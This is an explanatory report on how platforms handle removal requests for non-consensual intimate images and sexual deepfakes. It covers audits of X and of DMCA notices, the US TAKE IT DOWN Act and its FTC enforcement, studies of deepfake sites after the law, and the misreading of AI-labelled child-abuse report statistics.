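*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared two forms on X's help pages, one for copyright complaints and one for reporting non-consensual nudity under X's own rules. It first appeared as a preprint and was scheduled for publication in October 2026 at a peer-reviewed computing conference.

The researchers used a generative model to make five pictures, each of a young white woman nude from the waist up with her face visible. They kept the women similar so that any bias among moderators would not distort the comparison. They ran every picture through facial recognition and reverse image searches and used only those that matched nobody. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, with the hashtags #porn, #hot and #xxx and no other text.

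The researchers waited at least ten days before reporting the posts, partly to give X a chance to find them itself. All 50 were still up when the reporting began. This is unsurprising, because X allows consensual adult nudity and nothing in the posts suggested a lack of consent.

The researchers then used five more accounts, each posing as one of the women, to file one report per post. Each nudity report had three short sentences, in which the supposed victim said she was the woman pictured and did not consent, and asked X to remove the post immediately. The researchers wanted the copyright reports to be almost as short, but X asked for more information after a brief message in a trial run, so they added the declarations that the DMCA requires.

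| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25, on five accounts | 25, on five accounts |
| Days online before the report | 17 to 19 | 10 to 12 |
| Removed within 21 days of the report | 25 | 0 |
| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | No removals |
| Penalty for the posting account | Temporary suspension of all five | None |
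| What X told the poster | The full complaint, by email | Nothing |
| Average views per post over three weeks | 7.36 | 9.08 |

As written, X's own rule was the stricter of the two. It calls for immediately and permanently suspending the original poster of non-consensual nudity, but X did not even warn those five accounts.

X removed pictures quickly after copyright reports, but probably not quickly enough to prevent most of the harm. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. If a victim finds a picture the day after someone posts it and X takes another 20 hours to remove it, the picture comes down after that peak.

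### How far the result reaches

X handled the copyright complaints in batches, removing all copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may represent only about five decisions. The difference between the two forms is still hard to attribute to chance. If X had made ten such decisions, five for each form, and granted five of them for reasons unrelated to the form, there would have been a 1 in 252 chance that all five were copyright complaints.

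The lack of removals in the nudity group is weaker evidence about how often X acts on such reports in general. With 25 independent decisions, there would be a 5% chance of no removals even if X normally removed 11% of reported posts. With only five independent decisions, the same would be true if X normally removed 45%. X evidently did act against some posts, since its transparency report for the second half of 2024 lists a large total for non-consensual nudity. Both sources can be right, because X may deal first with posts that many people see. The test posts had about eight views each and came from accounts with an average of 34 followers. The reports also came from new accounts with no history.

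Li, the lead author, says in a university article, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." The results fit that reading, but the two reports differed in more than their legal force. The copyright notice contained a link to an original, a signature and a sworn statement. The nudity report made a claim that a moderator could not easily check about a picture labelled as pornography, on a site that permits pornography. A longer nudity report might have fared better. But X had a working procedure for copyright complaints, and asked for missing details, largely because the law gave it reason to. The test can't separate the effect of the threat of a lawsuit from the effect of the procedure that companies have built in response to it.

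A second test, on a platform with equally good procedures for both kinds of report, would help settle this. Li and colleagues tested only X, over about four weeks, with pictures of women of one race and a narrow age range. They acknowledge most of these limits and suggest repeating the work with reporters of other skin tones and genders.

In one trial run, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. X removed only the reported copy, even when the same account had posted both. A victim therefore has to find and report every copy, and wait for a response to each report.

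#### Twenty-five notices that were probably invalid

The copyright group also provides evidence of over-removal, which Li and colleagues do not stress. X removed all 25 images in the group, although the notices carried invented names and postal addresses that the researchers had picked at random. The ownership claim was probably wrong too, because US law does not recognise copyright in a picture that someone made only by typing a prompt into an AI model.

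X could hardly have known any of this from the notices. The DMCA requires a platform to check whether a notice is complete, but not whether its claims are true. The same procedure would have worked for someone who wanted to remove a lawful nude that an adult had posted of herself. The threat of damages discourages such false notices only if the victim can find the sender. In the university's article, Li expects a similar problem with any law that requires fast removal, and warns of "collateral damage".

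X removed none of the images reported for nudity, so those reports can't be used to measure over-removal. The researchers also didn't report any pictures that clearly deserved to stay up, such as nudes whose subjects had agreed to publication. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether a platform with a high removal rate examines its reports carefully or grants all of them.

### The ethics of posting fake nudes

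The researchers posted sexual images on a public site and asked a company to act on false statements, so they had to justify both. Their university's review board classed the project as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such boards can offer little in a case like this.

Using invented women spared real victims from having their images reposted for a test. Some risk remained because developers often train image generators on pictures of people who never agreed to it, and a generated face can match a living person's by chance. The team searched for such matches before posting. It did not promote the posts. It chose X over Reddit because unpaid volunteers moderate much of Reddit and would have had to look at the pictures.

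The copyright notices are harder to defend. The team argues that 25 notices added about 0.017% to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year, and that audits sometimes have to break a platform's rules. It cites an earlier project in which researchers made fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination, and court rulings in their favour. But those rulings concerned a law on computer misuse, not declarations under penalty of perjury. The strongest argument for the notices is that without them, there would have been no comparison for the lack of removals in the nudity group, and X could have said that it was slow with all reports from new accounts.

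### Why copyright seldom fits a deepfake

In most cases, a victim has no right to report a deepfake of herself as a copyright infringement, though reading about the test might lead her to think she should. She doesn't hold the copyright because she didn't make the image.

The colleague in the hypothetical case may have a copyright claim to part of the fake. If she took the holiday photo herself, and the "nudify" app kept her face, her hair and the beach behind her, the fake would copy parts of a photo she owns, and she could reasonably say so in a notice. If a friend took the photo, the friend owns it and would have to send the notice or authorise her to. If the man had trained a model on dozens of pictures of her and generated a new scene, the fake might not copy any single photo. The law on such cases is unsettled, but Li and colleagues think courts are unlikely to give the person depicted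 any copyright in the deepfake itself.

Even when a copyright claim is valid, X sends the poster the complaint, including the reporter's full name, email address and street address. For a woman whose abuser is a stranger or a former partner who does not know where she now lives, this could be more dangerous than leaving the image up. A lawyer or a removal service can send the notice for her, but many victims can't afford either. People who file a false copyright claim risk having to pay damages.

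*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of how victims report such images, argues that the reporting systems add to the harm. It uses the idea of institutional betrayal, the harm people suffer when an institution they depend on fails them. A clear example is telling a victim, in effect, that X protects the photographer's rights and not hers.

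### What happened to 70,000 reported addresses

The X test covered one large company, and most NCII is not on X. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, takes a wider view by studying real copyright notices from Lumen, a Harvard archive to which companies such as Google send copies of the removal requests they receive.

The team searched Lumen for terms such as "revenge porn" and "sextortion", then used a language model to discard irrelevant notices and sort the rest. The lead author checked 50 results from each step and agreed with the model on 49 in the first and all 50 in the second. The filtering left 1,564 notices, which listed 70,502 web addresses. Adult performers, or people acting for them, sent 1,514 of the notices (97%) because others had reposted their paid content. The other 50 concerned private images, such as a nude selfie that a former boyfriend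 had published.

Software checked the pages daily for up to 61 days after each notice to see whether they still worked and whether Google still listed them. If a notice had more than 50 addresses, the software checked a random 50.

| Time since the notice | Gone from the website | Gone from Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours, all notices | 4.02% | 10.32% |
| About a week, performers' content | 6.5% | 31% |
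| About a week, private images | 36% | 87% |
| 61 days, all notices | About 47% | 99.96% |

Google took a median of 11.37 days to remove a page from its search results, far longer than X's 20 hours. But it eventually removed almost every page, and it acted faster on private images than on performers' content.

The 4% in the website column is the share of pages that disappeared within two days of a complaint, usually one sent to Google. Lumen rarely has the notices that people sent to the websites, so the researchers could not tell whether a given site had ever received one. Some people write to Google only after a site has ignored them for weeks, in which case the true wait was longer than the table suggests. Others may never have contacted the site, and a site can't ignore a notice it never received. The column therefore needs more care than it gets when it is quoted, as it often is, as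 proof that the DMCA fails.

The measure may also overstate removals. The software counted a page as gone if the site returned an error or redirected the visitor, so it could have counted pages that were still online on sites that blocked it. The figures for private images are especially uncertain because they come from 50 notices. The share of those pages still online fell from 95% to 64% between the fifth and sixth day, probably because one or two sites deleted many pages at once.

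The study's findings about where private images appear are the most useful for deepfake victims. In the previous two years, notices about private images had listed 3,521 different domains. The team examined the 13 that ranked near the top by both number of complaints and number of addresses. All but one ranked outside the country's 2,500 most visited adult sites, yet each had between 1.6 million and 55 million visits a month. Ten offered a way to send a copyright notice, but it is unknown whether anyone reads the notices. Point de Contact had a similar problem in France, where a few unresponsive hosts accounted for most of the images that stayed online.

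Lumen also held a few notices about deepfakes, although in theory it should hold none, because the people depicted do not own the copyright. Li and colleagues take these notices as a sign that victims will use any reporting form they can find.

### Tests since 2024

*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a later study of pirated video on Telegram rather than intimate images, confirms that a copyright notice does not guarantee removal even on a large service. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of reported posts for rights holders who wanted detailed infringement reports and 12.7% for those who wanted only a list of links. The gap suggests that detail helps, as the longer message did on X, but only three of the 14 rights holders who responded preferred only links. The study also left out channels where Telegram had confirmed a removal, so the rates understate Telegram's overall removals.

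The main check on sexual deepfake reporting since May 2026 has looked at whether platforms offer a way to report the images, not at what happens after a report. For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, journalists checked the reporting options on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. All except Apple's App Store had some way to report such images. The journalists did not post or report anything, so they could not say how long any platform took to act.

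X's form was among those they found, and it is a different route from the one that failed in 2024. According to X's *US Take It Down Act* page, people without an account can also use the form, and X promises to remove reported images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the person who reported them its decision. Nobody appears to have repeated the upload test on this route. A repeat could use the 2024 design almost unchanged, with the new form as a third group. The test should also include reports about pictures whose adult subjects had agreed to publication, because otherwise a platform that removed everything within an hour would get a perfect score.

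## The US Take It Down Act

X created its new form because a federal law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), requires one. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes, and it gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The criminal ban took effect at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), but platforms had a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026.

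### Which images count

The Act calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". It defines this as an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, AI or other technical means, and that a reasonable person, looking at it as a whole, could not tell from a real one. A cartoon falls outside the definition. A realistic fake with "made with AI" printed across it might too, because anyone who read the label would know the image was not real.

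The Act takes its narrow definition of "intimate" from an older statute, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. The image has to show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or sexual fluids or acts. A fake picture of someone in a bikini would not qualify. The Instagram video that the Oversight Board told Meta to remove, in which the woman's underwear was visible for a few frames, probably would not qualify either.

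Prosecutors have more to prove than a victim who wants an image removed. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, they must show that she did not consent, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The removal duty covers any intimate image of a person published without her consent. Under this wording, a platform might have to remove a news photograph of a protester who undressed in the street, although publishing it would not be a crime. The removal section also leaves out the "reasonable person" test of whether a forgery looks real, so a clumsy fake may have to come down even if its publisher can't be prosecuted.

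### From request to removal

The person shown in an image can file a removal request, and so can someone they authorise, such as a lawyer or a parent. A friend who finds the image cannot file without that authorisation. The request must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, and contact details. The person doesn't have to swear an oath or prove their identity. According to the FTC guide for businesses, they don't need an account on the platform either.

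The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. A request without a signature may therefore never start the 48-hour period. Unlike copyright law, the Act does not require the platform to ask for missing details.

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". This could spare victims some work, since X removed only the reported copy in the Michigan researchers' trial run. But the Act does not define reasonable efforts, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), and a cropped copy is not identical. The FTC suggests that platforms "consider" using hash matching to keep removed images from returning, and sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org. If the man who made the colleague's deepfake generates a new one from the same holiday photo,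 she has to file another removal request.

The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that serve the public and mainly offer a forum for users' own content, including messages and games. It also applies to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as part of its business. The Act exempts internet access providers, email, and sites that mostly publish material they select themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. A company that only rents out server space does not run a forum, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. In Point de Contact's French figures, hosts and access providers accounted for nearly all the NCII that stayed online.

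A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request separately, 1,000 of them could cost a company about $53 million. The removal section gives victims no right to sue, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

### What the law leaves out

The table compares the Act with the two notice systems that earlier sections described.

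| | Take It Down Act | US copyright law | EU's DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | The person shown, or someone she authorises | The copyright owner, or someone the owner authorises | Anyone |
| Deadline | 48 hours | "Expeditiously" | "Expeditiously" |
| Must the platform tell the uploader? | No | Yes | Yes, in a statement of reasons |
| How the uploader can get the image back | No procedure required | Counter-notice | Complaint to the platform, then a dispute body or a court |
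| False requests | No penalty in the Act | Damages for knowingly false claims | Platforms can suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded notices |
| Published figures | None required | None required | Statements of reasons and regular reports |

Suppose a woman sells nude pictures of herself online, and a former partner files a removal request in her name with a typed signature. The platform removes the pictures, and the Act does not require it to tell her why or to consider her objection. The former partner may have broken another law by signing as her, but she would have to find out who sent the request before she could use that law.

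The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. This protection applies only if facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that deleted everything without looking might not qualify. The condition probably matters little in practice, because Section 230 already protects most good-faith removals.

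### Enforcement so far

Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Microsoft and Tumblr's owner Automattic. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* urges platforms to give every request a number and to tell people whether they removed the image and, if not, why. The Act requires neither, but both would help a victim prove that a platform had missed the deadline.

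On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that ignored a valid removal request or offers no way to make one. In a blog post for businesses, the FTC (2026) advised platforms to "be prepared to demonstrate compliance". Companies therefore have good reason to record when each request arrived and when they acted on it, although they don't have to publish this information.

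A day later, the FTC (2026) warned twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, without naming them. In its published template, the FTC (2026) wrote that staff had reason to believe the recipient was a covered platform and had given people no way to request removal. It asked for a reply within 48 hours and said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

A nudify company could argue that the Act doesn't cover it. Its tool makes a picture for one customer, who may publish it somewhere else. A service that isn't a forum is covered only if it regularly publishes, hosts or makes available NCII, though "make available" may be broad enough to include such a tool. Even then, a request form on a nudify site would help few victims, because the company can't remove the picture from the social network where the customer posted it.

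The FTC's later steps have been smaller. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer alert for people who have waited 48 hours without a result. In October the FTC (2026) announced a lawsuit against a company that it accuses of misleading victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish someone's intimate images. The company had promised to identify the criminals and end the attacks. The case concerns false advertising, not a platform's duty to remove images.

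As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case or settlement against a platform under the removal section, and the FTC does not appear to have published the number of complaints it has received. This may mean that platforms are complying, that investigations are still under way or that the agency has done little. Limited funding could partly explain the lack of public enforcement. Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* reports that Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that the agency would need more staff and better systems to enforce the Act, and that the subcommittee's chair acknowledged that the agency's flat budget of $425.7 million would not cover its rising costs.

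Criminal enforcement against people who post images has moved faster. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had announced two arrests by mid-June, according to Orrick. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a flurry of prosecutions and raised serious questions about some of them.

The Act doesn't cover advertisements for nudify apps. A group of senators complained that such advertising had continued in a letter to Meta that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published on 18 November. They cited the research group AI Forensics, which had linked more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since January to one network of 444 apps. Meta told the magazine WIRED that it had identified just over 3,000 advertisements linked to the network's web domains and had already removed most of them. AI Forensics' count is 28 times Meta's, though the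 two may have used different methods to match advertisements to the network. The gap makes Meta's claim to have removed 344,000 nudify advertisements in an earlier period less impressive, because that figure doesn't show how many the company missed. The senators asked Meta for yearly totals by 9 December.

### Request forms without published results

The reporting forms that Indicator's journalists checked in May differ widely. X offers an option named after the Act, and YouTube has a dedicated form for it. Bluesky puts deepfakes under "Adult content", and Tumblr's form names the Act but does not mention AI. Indicator found no option for deepfakes in Snapchat's app. It also found no reporting link that worked without logging in on five of the 16 platforms, including Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch, although Roblox promised one from the day of the deadline. Victims may also struggle to find the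 forms through a search engine, because advertisements for paid removal services can push the forms down the page.

How platforms receive requests under the Act will affect any statistics about them. A platform with a separate form can count the requests easily, but one that receives them through its general reporting menu has to decide which reports were valid legal requests. A strict reading of "valid" would reduce the total and raise the share handled in time.

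None of the company reports described earlier gives a count of requests under the Act. Most cover periods before the duty began on 19 May 2026. Meta's report for the first half of 2026 runs past that date but has no separate line for NCII.

On the day of the deadline, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, proposed in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that platforms add the Act to their transparency reports. Pfefferkorn asks for the number of requests, the share granted or rejected as invalid, the average time to removal, the number of images put back, and the number of different people for whom requests were filed. Platforms would also name the companies that file on victims' behalf and explain how they count a request that falls under several laws. A teenager's nude selfie, for example, could count as NCII, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a copyright violation or a breach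 of the platform's rules.

The number of different people making requests would be especially useful, because no platform discussed so far publishes it. It would show whether 10,000 requests came from 10,000 victims or from 200 who had to file 50 times each. The number of images put back would give a first idea of over-removal, but only at platforms that let uploaders object. Pfefferkorn's list does not include separate figures for AI-made and real images, or a count of the copies platforms found themselves. Without separate figures for AI-made images, even a platform that adopted the whole list could not show how the Act works for deepfake victims. The share of valid requests not met within 48 hours would also show compliance with the Act more directly than an average time to removal.

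Pfefferkorn thought it reasonable to expect figures by the end of 2026. The first reports to cover a full half-year under the Act should appear in early 2027, if companies choose to include such figures.

### Whether 48 hours is fast enough

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (2025) makes the case for speed in its title. The time before the request matters too, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a picture gets half of its remaining views in each 24-hour period. The colleague's deepfake went up on Monday at 9 a.m., and by the time she reported it on Wednesday at 9 a.m., it had received 75% of the views it would ever get if left up. If the network used its full 48 hours, the figure would reach about 94% before the picture came down. Removal within 24 hours would have stopped it at 87.5%, and removal within six hours at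 79%. The figure would also have been 79% if she had found and reported the picture six hours after it appeared and the network had taken the full 48 hours.

The Act's 48-hour limit is slow for a post that spreads quickly and fades. X removed the Michigan researchers' pictures about 20 hours after a copyright complaint, so a large platform can act faster. The limit matters less for a picture that attracts a few visitors every day for years on a pornography site. Pfefferkorn's research on AI-generated CSAM found that victims fear their images will come up whenever someone searches for their name. For them, getting the picture removed at all matters more than how quickly it happens.

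A shorter deadline would also leave moderators less time to check whether a request was genuine. Hiding the image during the review, as Harlan and colleagues favour, would ease that problem. The Act allows this but doesn't require it.

### Did the law reduce the number of deepfakes?

Besides providing for removal, the law includes a criminal ban meant to deter people from posting deepfakes at all. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) tested whether the ban had this effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed because a service provider had cut it off. The study treated the two events as one shock because they were too close together to separate their effects.

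The researchers collected weekly figures from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites: the anonymous message board 4chan and two pornography sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections. They chose the weights so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section before the vote. If the law had deterred people, the figures for the deepfake section should have dropped below those for the mix afterwards.

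| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the control after 28 April | Sections with a break at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | 737 more | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | 111 more | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | 103 more | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | 11 more | 1 of 56 |
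| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | 17 more | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | 65 fewer | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | 3,294 more | 1 of 10 |

The last column shows how the study tested whether a result could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the calculation for every other section as if the law had targeted it, then ranked the results. "1 of 51" means that the deepfake section had the largest break. 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so even the top-ranked section could rank first by chance one time in ten.

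The increase on Website A was large compared with its deepfake section's average of about 1,500 posts a week over the whole period. On 4chan, the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests board and judged that 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Posters often described the people in the pictures as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

The study provides good evidence that deepfakes did not decline on these sites, but weaker evidence that the law and the shutdown caused the increase. Activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the vote and around the time of a British online-safety deadline, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. AI image tools also kept improving during those months, which would have increased posting in the AI sections more than in the others even without the law. On Website B, users choose the labels,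 and a picture tagged "AI-generated" may show a woman who does not exist.

The data also end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so the study can't show whether the 48-hour rule works. It does identify sites where the rule may fail. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that Website A, whose servers and domains pointed to Belize, had no procedure for removing content and, as far as they could tell, honoured neither copyright notices nor requests under the Act. Website B seemed to comply with removal requests, and kept a list of more than 700 names and companies whose material it would not host. 4chan explains how to file a request under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, so a request may arrive too late to matter. If deepfakes move from large platforms to sites like Website A, the large platforms' removal totals will fall, and those platforms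 could present this as progress in their reports.

### The free-speech objection

Pfefferkorn and many internet-rights groups expect platforms to remove too much. A company that ignores a valid request risks a $53,088 penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture risks almost nothing. It has 48 hours to decide, and it doesn't have to hear from the uploader or follow up with someone who makes a false accusation. Pfefferkorn expects sex workers, queer and trans people, and critics of the government to be most at risk. Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." Pfefferkorn also predicts uneven enforcement, with companies close to the administration, particularly X, facing few consequences.

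The pressure on platforms to remove images depends on how likely they are to be penalized. Suppose a wrong removal costs a platform $10 in complaints and lost goodwill. If the FTC fined platforms for every valid request they ignored, their cheapest policy would be to remove any image with more than a 1 in 5,300 chance of being NCII. If it fined them for one in a thousand, the threshold would rise to about 16%. The FTC has brought no public case so far, so platforms may feel much less pressure than the maximum penalty alone would create, which is better for lawful speech but worse for victims.

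Victims' advocates reply, as they do in Europe, that a wrong removal is easier to undo than the spread of a deepfake. The Act's sponsors, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, stress in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* that victims can now ask for removal and platforms must act. The voluntary system had failed some victims, since X removed none of the 25 pictures that the Michigan researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. The Act's definition of "intimate" also limits the scope for censorship, so a president could not use the Act against an insulting cartoon or a clothed deepfake unless a platform misapplied it.

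X has accepted copyright notices with invented names, which suggests that platforms could easily misapply the Act. Nobody has yet measured how often they do, and the European figures on appeals don't show how many wrong removals began with a false report.

Pfefferkorn does not want to abolish the removal duty. Techdirt quotes no victims' group, but Pfefferkorn concedes their central point, that the duty could do a lot of good, and accepts that a request from the person shown may be the only sure way to tell NCII from lawful pornography. Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens after the image comes down. Congress could require platforms to tell the uploader and review objections, and could penalise people who knowingly file false requests, without extending the deadline. Telling the uploader does carry a risk for victims. X, for example, forwards copyright complaints with the sender's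 address, so the message would have to leave out the victim's name and contact details. Platforms can already do most of this voluntarily, and those that did could also publish how many removals they reversed.

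## Child-abuse reports labelled as AI in the United States

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images of minors as well as adults, but it doesn't require platforms to publish anything. US companies also have an older duty to report suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that makes the reports available to the police. NCMEC publishes yearly totals, and its count of reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. It has since said that none of them concerned an AI-made image and that 99.6% did not concern child abuse.

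### What companies have to report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a company to report apparent CSAM "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. According to PolicyRisk's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a company that knowingly fails to report risks a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller. The section sets no fine for reports that turn out to be wrong.

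Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC that companies do not have to look for abuse, remove what they have reported or send substantive information about it. In 2024 the U.S. Congress extended the time companies must keep a report's contents from 90 days to a year, but this preserves very little when a report is nearly empty.

The number of CyberTipline reports is not a count of removals, images or children. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports containing 61.8 million files, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports. NCMEC also sent platforms more than 172,000 notices in 2025 asking them to remove images, and it gives an average take-down time of 2.6 days. It doesn't give separate figures for AI-made images for either the notices or the take-down time.

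### One box, several meanings

In October 2023 NCMEC gave companies a "Generative AI" checkbox to mark reported material as AI-generated. According to the technical documentation, the label applies to a file that the company believes is AI-generated. In practice, Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies have ticked the box for very different things. A ticked box could mean that a user had made a new abuse image, typed a request for one, or tried to upload an old one to an AI tool. It could also mean that a company had found an old abuse image of a real child in the data it was collecting to train a model. A company could explain which it meant in a free-text field, but it did not have to.

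NCMEC had known about this ambiguity since at least February 2025, when Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed its staff for a Stanford study. In July the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first six months of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A day later it added a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, that the total also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports. NCMEC published a more careful blog post in the autumn, but it called the increase alarming and did not explain what the box could mean. A press release for a Senate bill on AI and CSAM then cited the newspaper as evidence that AI-generated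 material was spreading fast.

Bloomberg found the explanation in late January 2026, in an investigation that The Star republished as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had been scanning training data from outside sources before using it to build AI models. Its software compared the files with hashes of known abuse images of real victims, which seldom catches newly generated images.

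### Amazon's correction

In the same article, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" for its scans, which produced many false positives. Hash-matching software scores how similar two hashes are, and the operator decides how similar they must be to count as a match. A loose threshold catches more altered copies, but it also flags unrelated pictures that happen to have similar hashes.

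Amazon (2026) described its staff's review of the matches in a letter of 22 April 2026 to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The company had reported 1,098,047 items from its training data in 2025. Reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%).

Amazon's error rate, like Meta's, is lower as a share of all scanned content than as a share of flagged items. Amazon writes that it scanned billions of items. If that means two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, while only one in 457,000 was confirmed CSAM. False matches far outnumbered real ones because CSAM was so rare in the scanned content. Reports from people who had looked at the material were far more reliable. Child-protection hotlines sent Amazon 676 notifications in 2025, and the company judged 595 of them (88%) to be CSAM.

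Amazon reviewed its own reports, and its letter doesn't describe the method. A 99.6% error rate is embarrassing, but a million real abuse images in its training data would have been worse, so an outside check of a sample would be useful.

These mistakes took no lawful pictures off the internet. When Amazon writes that it "removed" the items, it means that it dropped them from its own data set. Any copies on the web stayed up. A social network that deleted pictures at the same setting could remove a million lawful ones and report their uploaders to the police.

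Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports gave almost no information about where the real images came from, so NCMEC could not trace them or ask anyone to take them down. Amazon replied in January that it did not have this data. Three months later, it had sent NCMEC the web addresses it could find for confirmed images.

Amazon and NCMEC give different impressions of what NCMEC knew about the reports. In *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Engadget reports that Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would not be actionable. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026. Both statements can be true, because a warning that reports will lack detail does not imply that they will be wrong. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so neither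 organisation is a detached critic of the other.

### Two faults and two wrong headlines

Because the box on the form was ambiguous, readers in 2025 took Amazon's reports for hundreds of thousands of AI-made images. After Bloomberg cleared that up, headlines in January 2026 described a high volume of real abuse images in Amazon's training data. Because of the loose threshold, that volume was about 250 times too high, although the articles themselves mentioned false positives. A clearer form would have prevented the 2025 error, but preventing the second would have required a stricter threshold or a human check.

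Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC on the day Bloomberg published, asking it to correct the public misunderstanding and to redesign the form so that a company can easily state what part AI played in each case. The letter doesn't draft the new options, but the uses it lists would make a reasonable start. In an update a day later, Pfefferkorn pointed out that the form also has no field for the details of a hash match, which would have shown how Amazon found its items.

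NCMEC promptly replied that it was in an early stage of rebuilding its reporting systems over several years, partly to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". But it argued that even with a good form, companies decide how much information to provide, and that Amazon had chosen not to give detail.

Amazon's system filled in the same form a million times, so it could easily have selected a "found in training data" option if the form had offered one. A new option would help less where a person has to judge whether a picture is AI-made, because companies have rarely used the existing option for that.

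### What the other reports were about

NCMEC's blog post *The Work Never Stops* (31 March 2026) separates out Amazon's reports and sorts the rest by type. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the same breakdown in slightly different words.

| What the report was about | Reports in 2025 | New AI-made image? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | About 1.1 million, of which Amazon later confirmed 4,376 | No |
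| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 | Not normally, since these images were found and not made |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to make CSAM | Over 30,000 | Attempted, but the tool may have refused |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no prompt in the report | Over 145,000 | Unclear |
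| Other uses, such as chats | Over 3,000 | Not normally |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | Over 133,000 | Unknown |

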